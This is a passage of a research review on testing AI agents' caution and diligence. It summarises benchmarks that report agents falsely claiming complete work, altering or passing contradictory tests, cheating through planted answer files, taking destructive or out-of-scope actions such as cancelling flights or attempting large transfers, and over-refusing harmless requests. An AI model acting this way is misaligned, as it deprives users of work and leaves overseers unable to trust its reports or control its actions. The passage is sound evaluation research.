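The effect of incomplete instructions also depends on which part is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the context or the rules about permitted actions were either ambiguous or absent. They tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was absent, agents completed 14% of tasks, compared with 77% when they had the full instructions. When the rules were absent, agents still completed 78% of tasks, but the share of runs that stayed within the rules fell from 99% to 5%.

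The agents can hardly be faulted for the 5% result, since nothing hinted that there was a restriction to ask about. The runs with ambiguous rules are a fairer test, and agents stayed within the rules in 47% of them. They rarely asked about rules in either case, perhaps because an unclear rule doesn't stop the work the way an unclear goal does.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on judgment. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces with tools such as email, files and bookings. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, by asking or by explaining why it won't proceed. For example, one instruction is to save the ticket from the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291. The paired instruction omits the booking number, and the inbox contains several such emails. Other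 pairs involve contradictory instructions, a broken tool, or a warning that the agent discovers during the work.

Caution under ambiguity can be tested with pairs of tasks in which the agent should act on one and refuse the other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random between acting and refusing passes at most 25% of pairs on average. The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of pairs.

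| Model | d′ | Criterion (positive = readier to act) | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 | 33.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 performed almost exactly like the hypothetical Agent A. It held back on 19% of the tasks it should have carried out. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two kinds of task about as well, but needed much more evidence before it held back.

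A few sentences in the prompt can shift a model's criterion substantially. Liu, Zhang and colleagues told models to check every request for gaps and contradictions and never to guess. Claude Opus 4.7 then held back on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out and passed fewer pairs, though its d′ hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too ready to act, passed 63% of pairs, up from 40%, and its d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90. The instruction had opposite effects on the two models' pass rates because they started from different criteria.

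Two features of the scoring call for some caution. GPT-5.4 judged the agents' replies, and its prompt included the behavior that each task was designed to elicit, which could have biased its judgments in borderline cases. The scoring also gives no credit for stating an assumption and going ahead, even where a mistake would do little harm and this is the sensible choice. An agent that stops without a word also fails, which is reasonable because the user learns nothing from it. Silent stops made up 18% of the runs in which the agent should have held back.

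### Actions that can't be undone

Under the ask-or-act rule, an agent should ask at a lower level of doubt when a mistake would be permanent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 69 kinds of operational task, such as deleting stale code branches or rolling back a release. It used 32 versions of each instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether the action would affect a contained development system or a shared production system. The files and tools stayed the same, and a program then checked what had changed.

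Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the stakes were low and in 64.0% when they were high. If a mistake becomes ten times as harmful, the highest chance of error at which acting is still worthwhile falls to a tenth of what it was, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points is far too small. The result held across all five combinations of model and harness. However, the study conveyed the stakes only through wording and ran the agents in a mode that didn't require confirmation, which may have implied permission to act.

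How precisely the instruction identified the target had a much larger effect on the outcome. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 68% were correct and within scope when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 9% when it used a phrase like "the old one". Agents asked more often when the target was vague, but they usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. They acted on the wrong object or too broadly in 27–46% of all runs, depending on the model and harness.

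Liu, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that agents that should have held back did so about as often in tasks that involved changing something (58.5%) as in tasks that involved only a report (61.8%). In one case, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account, and the transfers failed only because the simulated balance was $4,825. In another, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so the user received the warning after losing the ticket.

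In many of these failures, the agent noticed the problem and continued anyway. In the tasks where a warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of failing runs continued after a tool's output had included the sign. GPT-5.4, for example, described one file as confidential and embargoed, then analyzed its contents. A test that scored only whether the agent mentioned the problem would have given this run credit.

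### Guessing at facts

Questions that have no answer, or whose answer the model doesn't know, are a simpler test. The model can't ask anyone for clarification or damage anything, so it can only answer or decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers and tested 20 models on them. Larger models were little better at declining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science.

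The reason may again be that models fail to act on what they detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't indicate when it isn't.

More recent models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to guess. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

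The denominator leaves out the questions a model gets right, so the rate can mislead. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which, combined with its 11% rate, implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but a user who can't check the answers might still be better off with Carbon.

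### Simulated users and free questions

Most tests of whether agents ask for clarification use a language model as the user, and such users are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer service tasks. The simulated users inflated agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, while the real people expressed dissatisfaction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

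The larger problem for a test of caution is that a simulated user never loses patience. If there is no penalty for questions, then under the ask-or-act rule the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt, and a test that rewards only the final result will favor an agent like B. The researcher has to penalize questions, either through precision, as in Ask-F1, or through an explicit penalty, as Dong and colleagues do.

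The number of questions is only part of the burden on the user. When required to ask questions in *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked the user about six per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they learned almost the same amount. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to Claude reading the code first and asking only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would be unlikely to know.

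The timing of a question also matters, because an agent that asks late may already have built a good deal on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions per model on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But some gaps only come to light during the work, so an early question isn't always possible.

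### Does caution carry over?

A model that is careful in one situation tends to be somewhat more careful in others. In the published scores for the eight situations in *AgentAbstain*, a model's rate of holding back in one situation correlates about .38 on average with its rate in another, counting only pairs in which the model could do the complete task. That is lower than the .52 that Zhao and colleagues found for planning across kinds of work. But each rate is based on at most 30 to 39 pairs, and the noise from such small samples lowers correlations, so the true figure is probably higher. Some of the correlation, though, may come from the harnesses, which differed between developers.

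A model's pass rate can still differ widely between ambiguous and contradictory instructions. GPT-5.4 passed 50% of the pairs with an ambiguous instruction but only 19% of those with contradictory instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33% and 64%, respectively. If a test included only one kind of instruction, which model ranked higher would depend on the kind chosen.

Models can also rank differently on different kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 of four models on database tasks (57.5%) and the worst on software tasks (29.9%). Trinh and colleagues regard poor help-seeking as a property of the model more than of the task. The low scores in both domains support that view, but the change in ranking doesn't. More encouragingly, when they rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for better questions in one domain, its questions also improved in the other.

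The harness can matter as much as the model. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 11% in the open-source OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking an explicit option. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 27% of incomplete tasks in one harness and in 9–11% in the other three. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back on 79% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 92% in another, but there it also completed fewer of the tasks it should have carried out.

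We also can't safely infer that a model that is cautious about facts will be cautious with tools. Google's Gemini 4 models rarely guess on factual questions, while the earlier Gemini 3 Flash was the most ready to act of the 17 models in *AgentAbstain*. This is not a direct comparison because the models are from different generations, but the two tests also reward different things. A model that declines a trivia question loses only a point, whereas one that holds back on a task leaves the user's work undone. Card games that measure risk taking are even less like tool use, since the player has nobody to ask.

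## How can diligence and responsibility be tested?

Researchers can test diligence and responsibility by comparing what the user requested, what the agent did and what it reported. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many agents skipped parts of long tasks, called unfinished work complete, or took shortcuts that defeated the purpose of the task. There is only weak evidence that agents that do well on one of these measures also do well on the others.

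Productiveness and responsibility translate into five acts that a trajectory can show.

| Act | What the researcher records | Who or what judges it | What could fake a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking work before declaring it finished | Whether the agent ran or reread its work | A program that searches the trajectory | Running tests that are too easy to fail |
| Completing every part of a long task | The share of required items the agent handled | A program that compares the items with the tool calls | Opening every file but reading one line of each |
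| Reporting failures truthfully | The final message, set against the trajectory or a hidden check | A program for the facts, usually a model for the wording | Never claiming that anything is finished |
| Staying within the assignment | Changes to files and settings that the task didn't need | A program for the changes, a person or model for what the task needed | Doing very little |
| Keeping to the purpose of a rule | Whether the agent took an available shortcut | A program, or a model that reads the trajectory | Not noticing the shortcut |

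An agent that does nothing would get perfect scores for truthful reporting, staying in scope and following rules, so these scores mean little unless the researcher also reports how much work the agent completed.

### What an agent's word is worth

Suppose two agents each receive 100 tasks, and hidden checks then show which results are correct.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks declared done | 90 | 70 |
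| Declared done and passed the check | 72 | 66 |
| False assurances | 18 | 4 |
| False assurances as a share of declarations | 20% | 5.7% |

A completes more tasks, but B's claims of completion are more reliable. A user who accepts every claim without checking gets six more good results from A than from B, and 14 more bad ones. A is the better choice only if the harm from a false assurance is less than 6/14, or 43%, of the benefit of a completed task. If each completed task saves the user an hour, A is better only if each false assurance takes less than about 26 minutes to clean up. In accounting or medicine, a false assurance could easily do more harm than that.

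The share of false assurances depends on skill as well as honesty. An agent that completed 98 tasks and declared all 100 done would have a rate of only 2%, even though it concealed every failure. A researcher can separate the two by measuring how often an agent claims success when it has failed. If every task that A and B did not declare done would have failed, A failed 28 tasks and claimed success on 18 of them (64%), while B failed 34 and claimed success on four (12%). Users can judge from the share of false assurances how far to trust a message that says "done", but the share of failures reported as successes is closer to a measure of responsibility.

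### Checking the work

Agents differ in whether they run the programs they build. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet ran its finished program in every trial, while Gemini Flash never did.

But running tests is weak evidence of care. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares coding agents' accepted submissions with their silent misses, or failures that came without warning. The agents ran some kind of test in 99.7% of the sampled runs, so recording only whether an agent tested could hardly distinguish careful runs from careless ones. Running the project's own test suite wasn't associated with fewer misses. The odds of a miss were 1.44 times as high when the agent had run it, though the interval of 0.90 to 2.29 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Agents may test more when a task is hard, which would hide some of the benefit of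 testing.

How well an agent checks its work probably matters more than whether it checks at all. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed submissions on engineering simulations. The agents often tried only a few cases and judged the results by criteria too general to show whether the numbers were right. In one run the agent's own tests passed, but the submission failed four of the five benchmark checks. The analysis leaves out successful submissions, so it can't show that better checks would have prevented the failures.

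A researcher could measure the quality of an agent's tests by running them on deliberately broken versions of its program and counting how many of the faults they catch. An agent couldn't score well by writing tests that always pass.

### Finishing long tasks and admitting gaps

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness and truthful reporting together. It gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in a job fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the agents had no technical reason to skip any. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

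A program counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of untouched files. Among the 774 incomplete runs, the reports divided as follows:

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete runs |
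|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Among incomplete runs, the share with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A report counts as misleading if it contains a false claim or doesn't explain how the agent scoped its review. The omission counts because the instructions asked for that explanation.

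Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that touched every file missed 32%. Touching every file did not guarantee thorough reading, since 18% of those runs covered less than half of the lines.

These rates don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of interconnected files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

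Agents also often omit steps in tasks that require action. *BABA-Bench* (2026) covers long cases in which an agent acts on behalf of a patient, with a limit of 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit. Every incomplete run by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended early, while the model Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. *BABA-Bench* attributes most unfinished cases to agents not finding the sequence of steps that would resolve them, so stopping early doesn't necessarily show a lack of persistence, since the agent may not have known what work remained.

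When agents report their work falsely, they usually overstate their success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents claimed completion in all nine final reports that contradicted the record. They admitted partial completion or failure in another 21 reports, none of which contradicted the record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) likewise classifies 69% of the unfaithful claims it examines as overstatements of success. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong branch of the project and reported "Done". A user can therefore trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success.

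Ordinary benchmarks do not measure whether an agent reports its work truthfully. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that an agent that truthfully reports a broken tool gets the same score as one that invents a result, provided both answers are wrong. Asking a language model to read the transcript is also unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that such judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, and false reports contain that same language. The judge needs independent facts, such as the list of untouched files that Smyth and colleagues supplied. Even then, a false report shows only that the agent was wrong about its work, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

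### Staying within the assignment

A responsible agent asked to fix one page of a website doesn't delete an old backup along the way. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with harmless requests that an agent could complete without touching anything else. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 500 scenarios and produced about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models. Products that let the agent act freely, such as Claude Code and Codex, took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

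The test measured judgment only when the prompt didn't state what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code never went beyond the task when the prompt included that statement, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when Qu and colleagues removed it. Without a list of permissions to follow, the agent had to infer from the task what the user would accept, as it must in most everyday requests.

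A researcher also has to decide which extra actions count. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks, which most users would object to. On system tasks, they created unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs. Writing a test script lowers an agent's score for staying within scope but raises its score for checking its work. Unless the researcher ignores temporary files the agent later deletes, the scoring rules alone could make diligence and restraint look like opposites.

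### Keeping to the purpose of a rule

Automated tests are meant to check whether a program does what its users need. An agent can sometimes make the tests pass without meeting that need, and a benchmark that scores only the test results would count this as success.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, exposed such shortcuts by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any solution that followed the instructions would fail the altered tests, so a pass showed that the agent had broken the instructions. A program could count the passes, and no one had to judge the agents' motives.

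GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic software tasks in which one expected result had been changed. In a version with two contradictory tests, it passed 54%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. On short, single-file tasks with one changed result, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. How scrupulous a model looks can therefore depend on the task.

The rate also depends on the instructions. GPT-5 passed 92% of short tasks with contradictory tests under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. A ranking of models from this benchmark therefore applies only to the instructions used.

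Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an obviously contradictory test can look like a mistake to repair, and that some agents repair it and say so, which is different from cheating in secret. The objection has some force, although an agent that changed a test in *ImpossibleBench* still ignored an explicit instruction.

The tasks in their own benchmark appear possible to complete honestly but also offer a way to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but a file elsewhere on the computer contains the answer. The benchmark counts trying to read the file as cheating, but not merely noticing it. Across ten categories of task, the average cheating rates of nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

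A low cheating rate can mean that an agent overlooked the opportunity to cheat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. They also acted less often on the clues they did find, so missed clues don't explain the whole difference. The harness can also affect the rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases in its developer's harness and 97% in a general one.

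Agents that take a shortcut often show some awareness of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) analyzes 681 runs in which agents exploited planted flaws in machine-learning tasks. In 59% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. But most of these agents presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, so an agent that spots a shortcut may not recognize that it defeats the purpose of the task.

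### Do the measures rise and fall together?

No one seems to have measured all five acts in the same set of models and correlated the results. Some studies have measured two of the acts, or one act in several settings.

Completeness and truthful reporting may be related. In Smyth and colleagues' published counts for the 11 models that attempted all five jobs, models that touched every file in a larger share of runs also tended to admit the gap more often when they had left files untouched (r ≈ .40). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.26 to .81.

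The results of tests for false claims and unearned answers depend on what counts as a false claim. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited five agents on the same 97 professional tasks. They reran the official grader to check each claim of success, and traced whether each correct answer came from work the agent had done.

| Agent | False claims of success | False claims with a concrete defect | Runs with unearned answers |
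|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 49 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 10 |

False claims correlate with unearned answers at .18 when all of them are counted, but at .92 when the count includes only those with a concrete defect behind them, such as a missing file or a wrong value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for most of the change, because about half of its false claims were milder overstatements. Five agents are far too few to establish whether the two behaviors reflect a common trait, but the example shows that the definition of a false claim can determine whether they appear to.

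Rule-keeping carries over only partly from one kind of task to another. In the cheating rates published by Phan and colleagues, the average correlation between two task categories is about .37, but it falls to about .18 without Claude Opus 5.5, which had low rates in almost every category. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge work task but in only 2% of board games, and GPT-6 Sol cheated in every creative writing task but in none of the software tasks.

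Broader studies of model behavior differ on how strongly different behaviors correlate. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of behavior such as deception, factual accuracy and shortcut-taking. The average correlation between tests was .11, and two tests of shortcut-taking weren't closely correlated. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found an average correlation of .54 across 37 behaviors in 24 models, with one component explaining 60% of the variance.

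Several differences could explain the gap. Petrova and Burden used models from nine developers, which vary more than models from a single company. One language model scored all their scenarios in a similar format. Their general component also correlated .72 with a measure of capability. Neither study tested diligence as such.

As with planning and checking, a fair test would need many runs of models from many developers, on all five measures. If the measures correlated .40 on average, a combined score would have an alpha of .77, high enough to treat them as one scale. Users could then expect an agent that reports truthfully to be more thorough than average. These correlations would support a single trait, although capability or similar training could also produce them.

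Correlations near zero would mean that the five acts are separate habits. A hospital that needed truthful reports would have to test for them directly, because a high score for thoroughness would not predict them. Some correlations could be negative. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, whether or not they did the work. An agent trained that way might persist longer but also overstate its results more often. Averaging the two into a single conscientiousness score would hide both tendencies.

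## Does self-reported conscientiousness predict careful behavior?

No study so far has shown that models that rate themselves as more conscientious work more carefully. But the existing tests are too small to rule out a relationship as weak as the one in people, and several measure habits only loosely related to careful work.

### When one model's self-rating changes

Han and colleagues gave the BFI and the self-regulation questionnaire to 12 instruction-tuned models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also gave the models four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

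In the risk task, 32 cards lie face down. Each good card adds points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model chooses in advance how many cards to turn over. In the bias task, it sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups. In the honesty task, it answers a factual question, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and later rates the same answer again. Comparing the first rating with the model's accuracy measures overconfidence, and comparing the two ratings measures inconsistency. In the sycophancy task, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a message from a user who prefers the opposite answer.

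Each model completed the self-ratings and behavioral tasks 27 times, with the same variations in system prompt and temperature as in the comparison of base and tuned models. Han and colleagues used regression to predict each behavior from the self-ratings, then checked whether each association ran in the direction that research on people would suggest. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, which is about what chance would produce. Han and colleagues report the same main findings in the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

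The coefficients for conscientiousness are just as mixed. A positive coefficient means higher self-rated conscientiousness was associated with more of the behavior, and coefficients in bold are statistically significant (*p* < .05).

| Behavior | Expected from people | All 12 models | Small | Large | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning over cards | Less | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
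| Stereotyping | Less | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.04 | **−0.09** | 0.07 |
| Inconsistent confidence | Less | 1.17 | 0.08 | −0.79 | −1.49 | −2.10 |
| Overconfidence | Less | **3.75** | **4.40** | 2.21 | 4.90 | **−3.12** |
| Giving in to the user | Unclear | **−6.42** | **−9.54** | −1.16 | −1.57 | 5.74 |

In the first four rows, where human research gives a clear expectation, nine of the 20 coefficients have the expected sign. Only four of the 20 are significant, two in each direction. The columns overlap because every small model is also one of the 12, so these are far fewer than 20 independent tests.

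Overconfidence matters most for careful work, because an overconfident agent won't stop to check. Higher self-rated conscientiousness went with more overconfidence, except in the Qwen family. The coefficients appear to be in each task's own units. If so, for each extra point on the five-point conscientiousness scale, the amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy grew by about four percentage points.

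The card game is a poor test of care. Suppose that one of the 32 cards is bad and each good card is worth 10 points. If turning over the bad card loses 250 points, a player who wants the highest expected score should turn over 6 cards. If the penalty is 100 points, the best number is 21. A model that worked this out would look timid in the first game and reckless in the second, although it was equally careful in both.

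Han and colleagues describe fitting a separate regression to each model, so their main result concerns within-model correlations, for example whether GPT-4o acts more cautiously on the runs in which it rates itself higher. It doesn't show whether models with higher average scores are more careful, which someone choosing between two models needs to know.

The pooled columns in the table may mix both kinds of comparison, because Han and colleagues don't specify whether those regressions hold the model constant. If the regressions don't, a single difference between two models is counted 27 times, as if each run were independent evidence, which would make chance differences look significant. This could partly explain why 24% of the associations were significant, when only about 5% should have been if self-ratings and behavior were unrelated.

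Larger models did somewhat better. The relationship between self-reports and behavior had the same direction as in human research in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Only Qwen 3's result was statistically distinguishable from 50%, and with 12 models there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would do that well by luck. The pattern is worth testing again on current models, but it is weak evidence that large models describe themselves accurately.

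### Do models that call themselves cautious act cautiously?

The questions in Big Five questionnaires may be the wrong ones for chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 questions about habits that vary among language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

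The statements formed five groups. The group closest to caution, which Contreras calls guardedness, contains 16 statements about being careful and declining ambiguous requests. To see how the models behaved, Contreras collected five replies from each model to each of 20 ordinary user requests, 2,500 in all. Contreras had 151 people rate a sample of 300 replies and three language models rate the full set, except that no model rated replies from its own developer's models.

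These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Habit | Self-rating and people's rating | Self-rating and language models' rating | People's and language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user, engaging) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgment) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
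| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |

The people and the language models agreed on caution more than on any other habit, so the models differed visibly in caution, but their self-ratings didn't match those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

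Noise can't explain this result. Random error in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate, and the limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Self-rated guardedness had a reliability of .94 and the human ratings .62, which gives

√(.94 × .62) = .76.

If the models had described their own caution accurately, the correlation would have been near .76, not −.14.

A much weaker relationship, such as a correlation of .10 to .20, the size found in humans, is harder to rule out. Contreras gives a 95% confidence interval of −.49 to .16, based on repeatedly resampling the data. The standard formula for a correlation among 25 cases gives a somewhat wider interval, about −.51 to .27. The wider interval includes the whole human range, though near its top, and the narrower one includes only the part up to .16.

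Guardedness is also only loosely related to deliberation. A model that refuses a harmless question about kitchen knives gets a high guardedness rating, but it hasn't thought before acting in any useful sense. The ratings probably reflect a model's general readiness to hold back (its criterion, *c*, in signal detection theory) more than its ability to tell when holding back is right (its sensitivity, d′). The models also only wrote replies, with no files to delete or tests to run.

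Verbosity was the only habit for which self-ratings came close to people's ratings, and even there the interval ran from −.18 to .70. Contreras suggests that this is because some habits are more desirable than others. Developers train models to value caution more than long answers, so a model may describe itself as careful regardless of how cautious it is. This explanation is a guess, but it fits models' tendency to choose flattering answers on questionnaires.

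Models' self-reports were inconsistent across question formats. Some questions had a model rate a statement about a habit, while others described a situation and offered four responses. Both kinds covered the same habits, but on average, the models' rankings on one were almost unrelated to their rankings on the other (*r* = −.07). A self-report that doesn't predict another self-report about the same habit is unlikely to predict how an agent handles a customer's files.

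In the responsiveness row, self-ratings correlated .53 with the language models' ratings and only .18 with people's. A researcher who had used only language models as judges would have concluded that this self-report worked fairly well. The difference between the two correlations was just significant (*p* = .042) in one of many possible comparisons, so it may not replicate. But self-ratings still correlated more strongly with the language models' ratings after adjusting for the length and formatting of replies, so the usual precautions might miss a bias shared by the agents and the language models judging them.

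### Planning in recorded agent runs

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a conscientiousness questionnaire and agents' behavior. They correlated models' BFI scores with two factors from the recorded trajectories, planful and deliberate, which they match to conscientiousness.

Self-rated conscientiousness correlated .12 with planfulness (*p* = .34). Its correlation with the deliberate factor was between −.20 and .12, the range for the pairs of factors and traits that Zhao and colleagues expected to match. The −.20 was for agreeableness, where models that rated themselves more agreeable used slightly less cooperative language.

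Across the six factors and five traits, the correlations averaged .11 in absolute value. If self-ratings were unrelated to behavior, chance alone would produce an average of about .10 in a sample of this size.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's description of itself has little to do with its observed personality, and contrast their correlations with a human benchmark of about .30. The contrast is less clear than it looks because a correlation of .12 has a wide margin of error.

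They don't give the number of models that took the questionnaire, but their *p*-values reveal it. For a correlation *r* among *n* models, the test statistic is

*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²).

Three published correlations each imply a sample size of about 65: *r* = .12 with *p* = .34 (a *t* of about 0.96), *r* = −.20 with *p* = .11, and *r* = .07 with *p* = .58. Because these figures are rounded, the true number could be a few higher or lower.

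The confidence interval is calculated with Fisher's transformation, which converts correlations to a scale on which the error is roughly normal. A correlation of .12 becomes 0.121 on this scale, with a standard error of 1/√(65 − 3) = 0.127. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.128 to 0.369, which converts back to a 95% interval of −.13 to .35.

That interval contains zero, the benchmark of .30 that Zhao and colleagues use, and the .10 to .20 that seems a fairer expectation for one trait and one kind of act. The result is therefore compatible both with no relationship and with one as strong as in people.

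Sixty-five models are too few to tell these apart reliably:

| True correlation | Chance that 65 models give a significant result | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 12% | 783 |
| .20 | 36% | 194 |
| .30 | 68% | 85 |

If the true correlation were .20, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. The largest questionnaire study, by Zierahn and colleagues, included 244 models, and detecting a correlation of .10 would take more than three times as many.

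Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every model as independent. The models with published factor scores come from only 11 developers, and models from the same developer tend to plan in similar ways. If the 65 models provided only as much information as 30 unrelated ones, the interval would widen to about −.25 to .46. Adding more versions of the same model families would do little to narrow the interval.

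The interval does exclude a strong relationship. If the correlation were .60 or more, high enough for self-ratings to replace observation, this study would almost certainly have detected it. A company that picks its coding agent by questionnaire score therefore learns little about how much the agent will plan, whether the true correlation is zero or .30.

The planful factor reveals little about whether an agent is careful, because it reflects announcing plans more than keeping to them. Even a perfectly accurate self-report of careful work could therefore correlate weakly with it. No one seems to have tested, across many models, whether conscientiousness scores correlate with more direct measures of care, such as how often an agent reports unfinished work as complete.

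### When every model calls itself careful

Correlations depend on how much scores vary. If every applicant for a job has a school average between 95 and 97, grades will barely predict who does well, even if they predict success among students in general. Self-rated conscientiousness has the same problem, because most chat models score high on it.

A standard formula shows how large the effect could be. Let *r* be the correlation in people, and *u* the spread of scores among models divided by the spread among people. If a given difference in self-rating goes with the same difference in behavior in both groups, and behavior varies just as much for other reasons, the correlation among models will be

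*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

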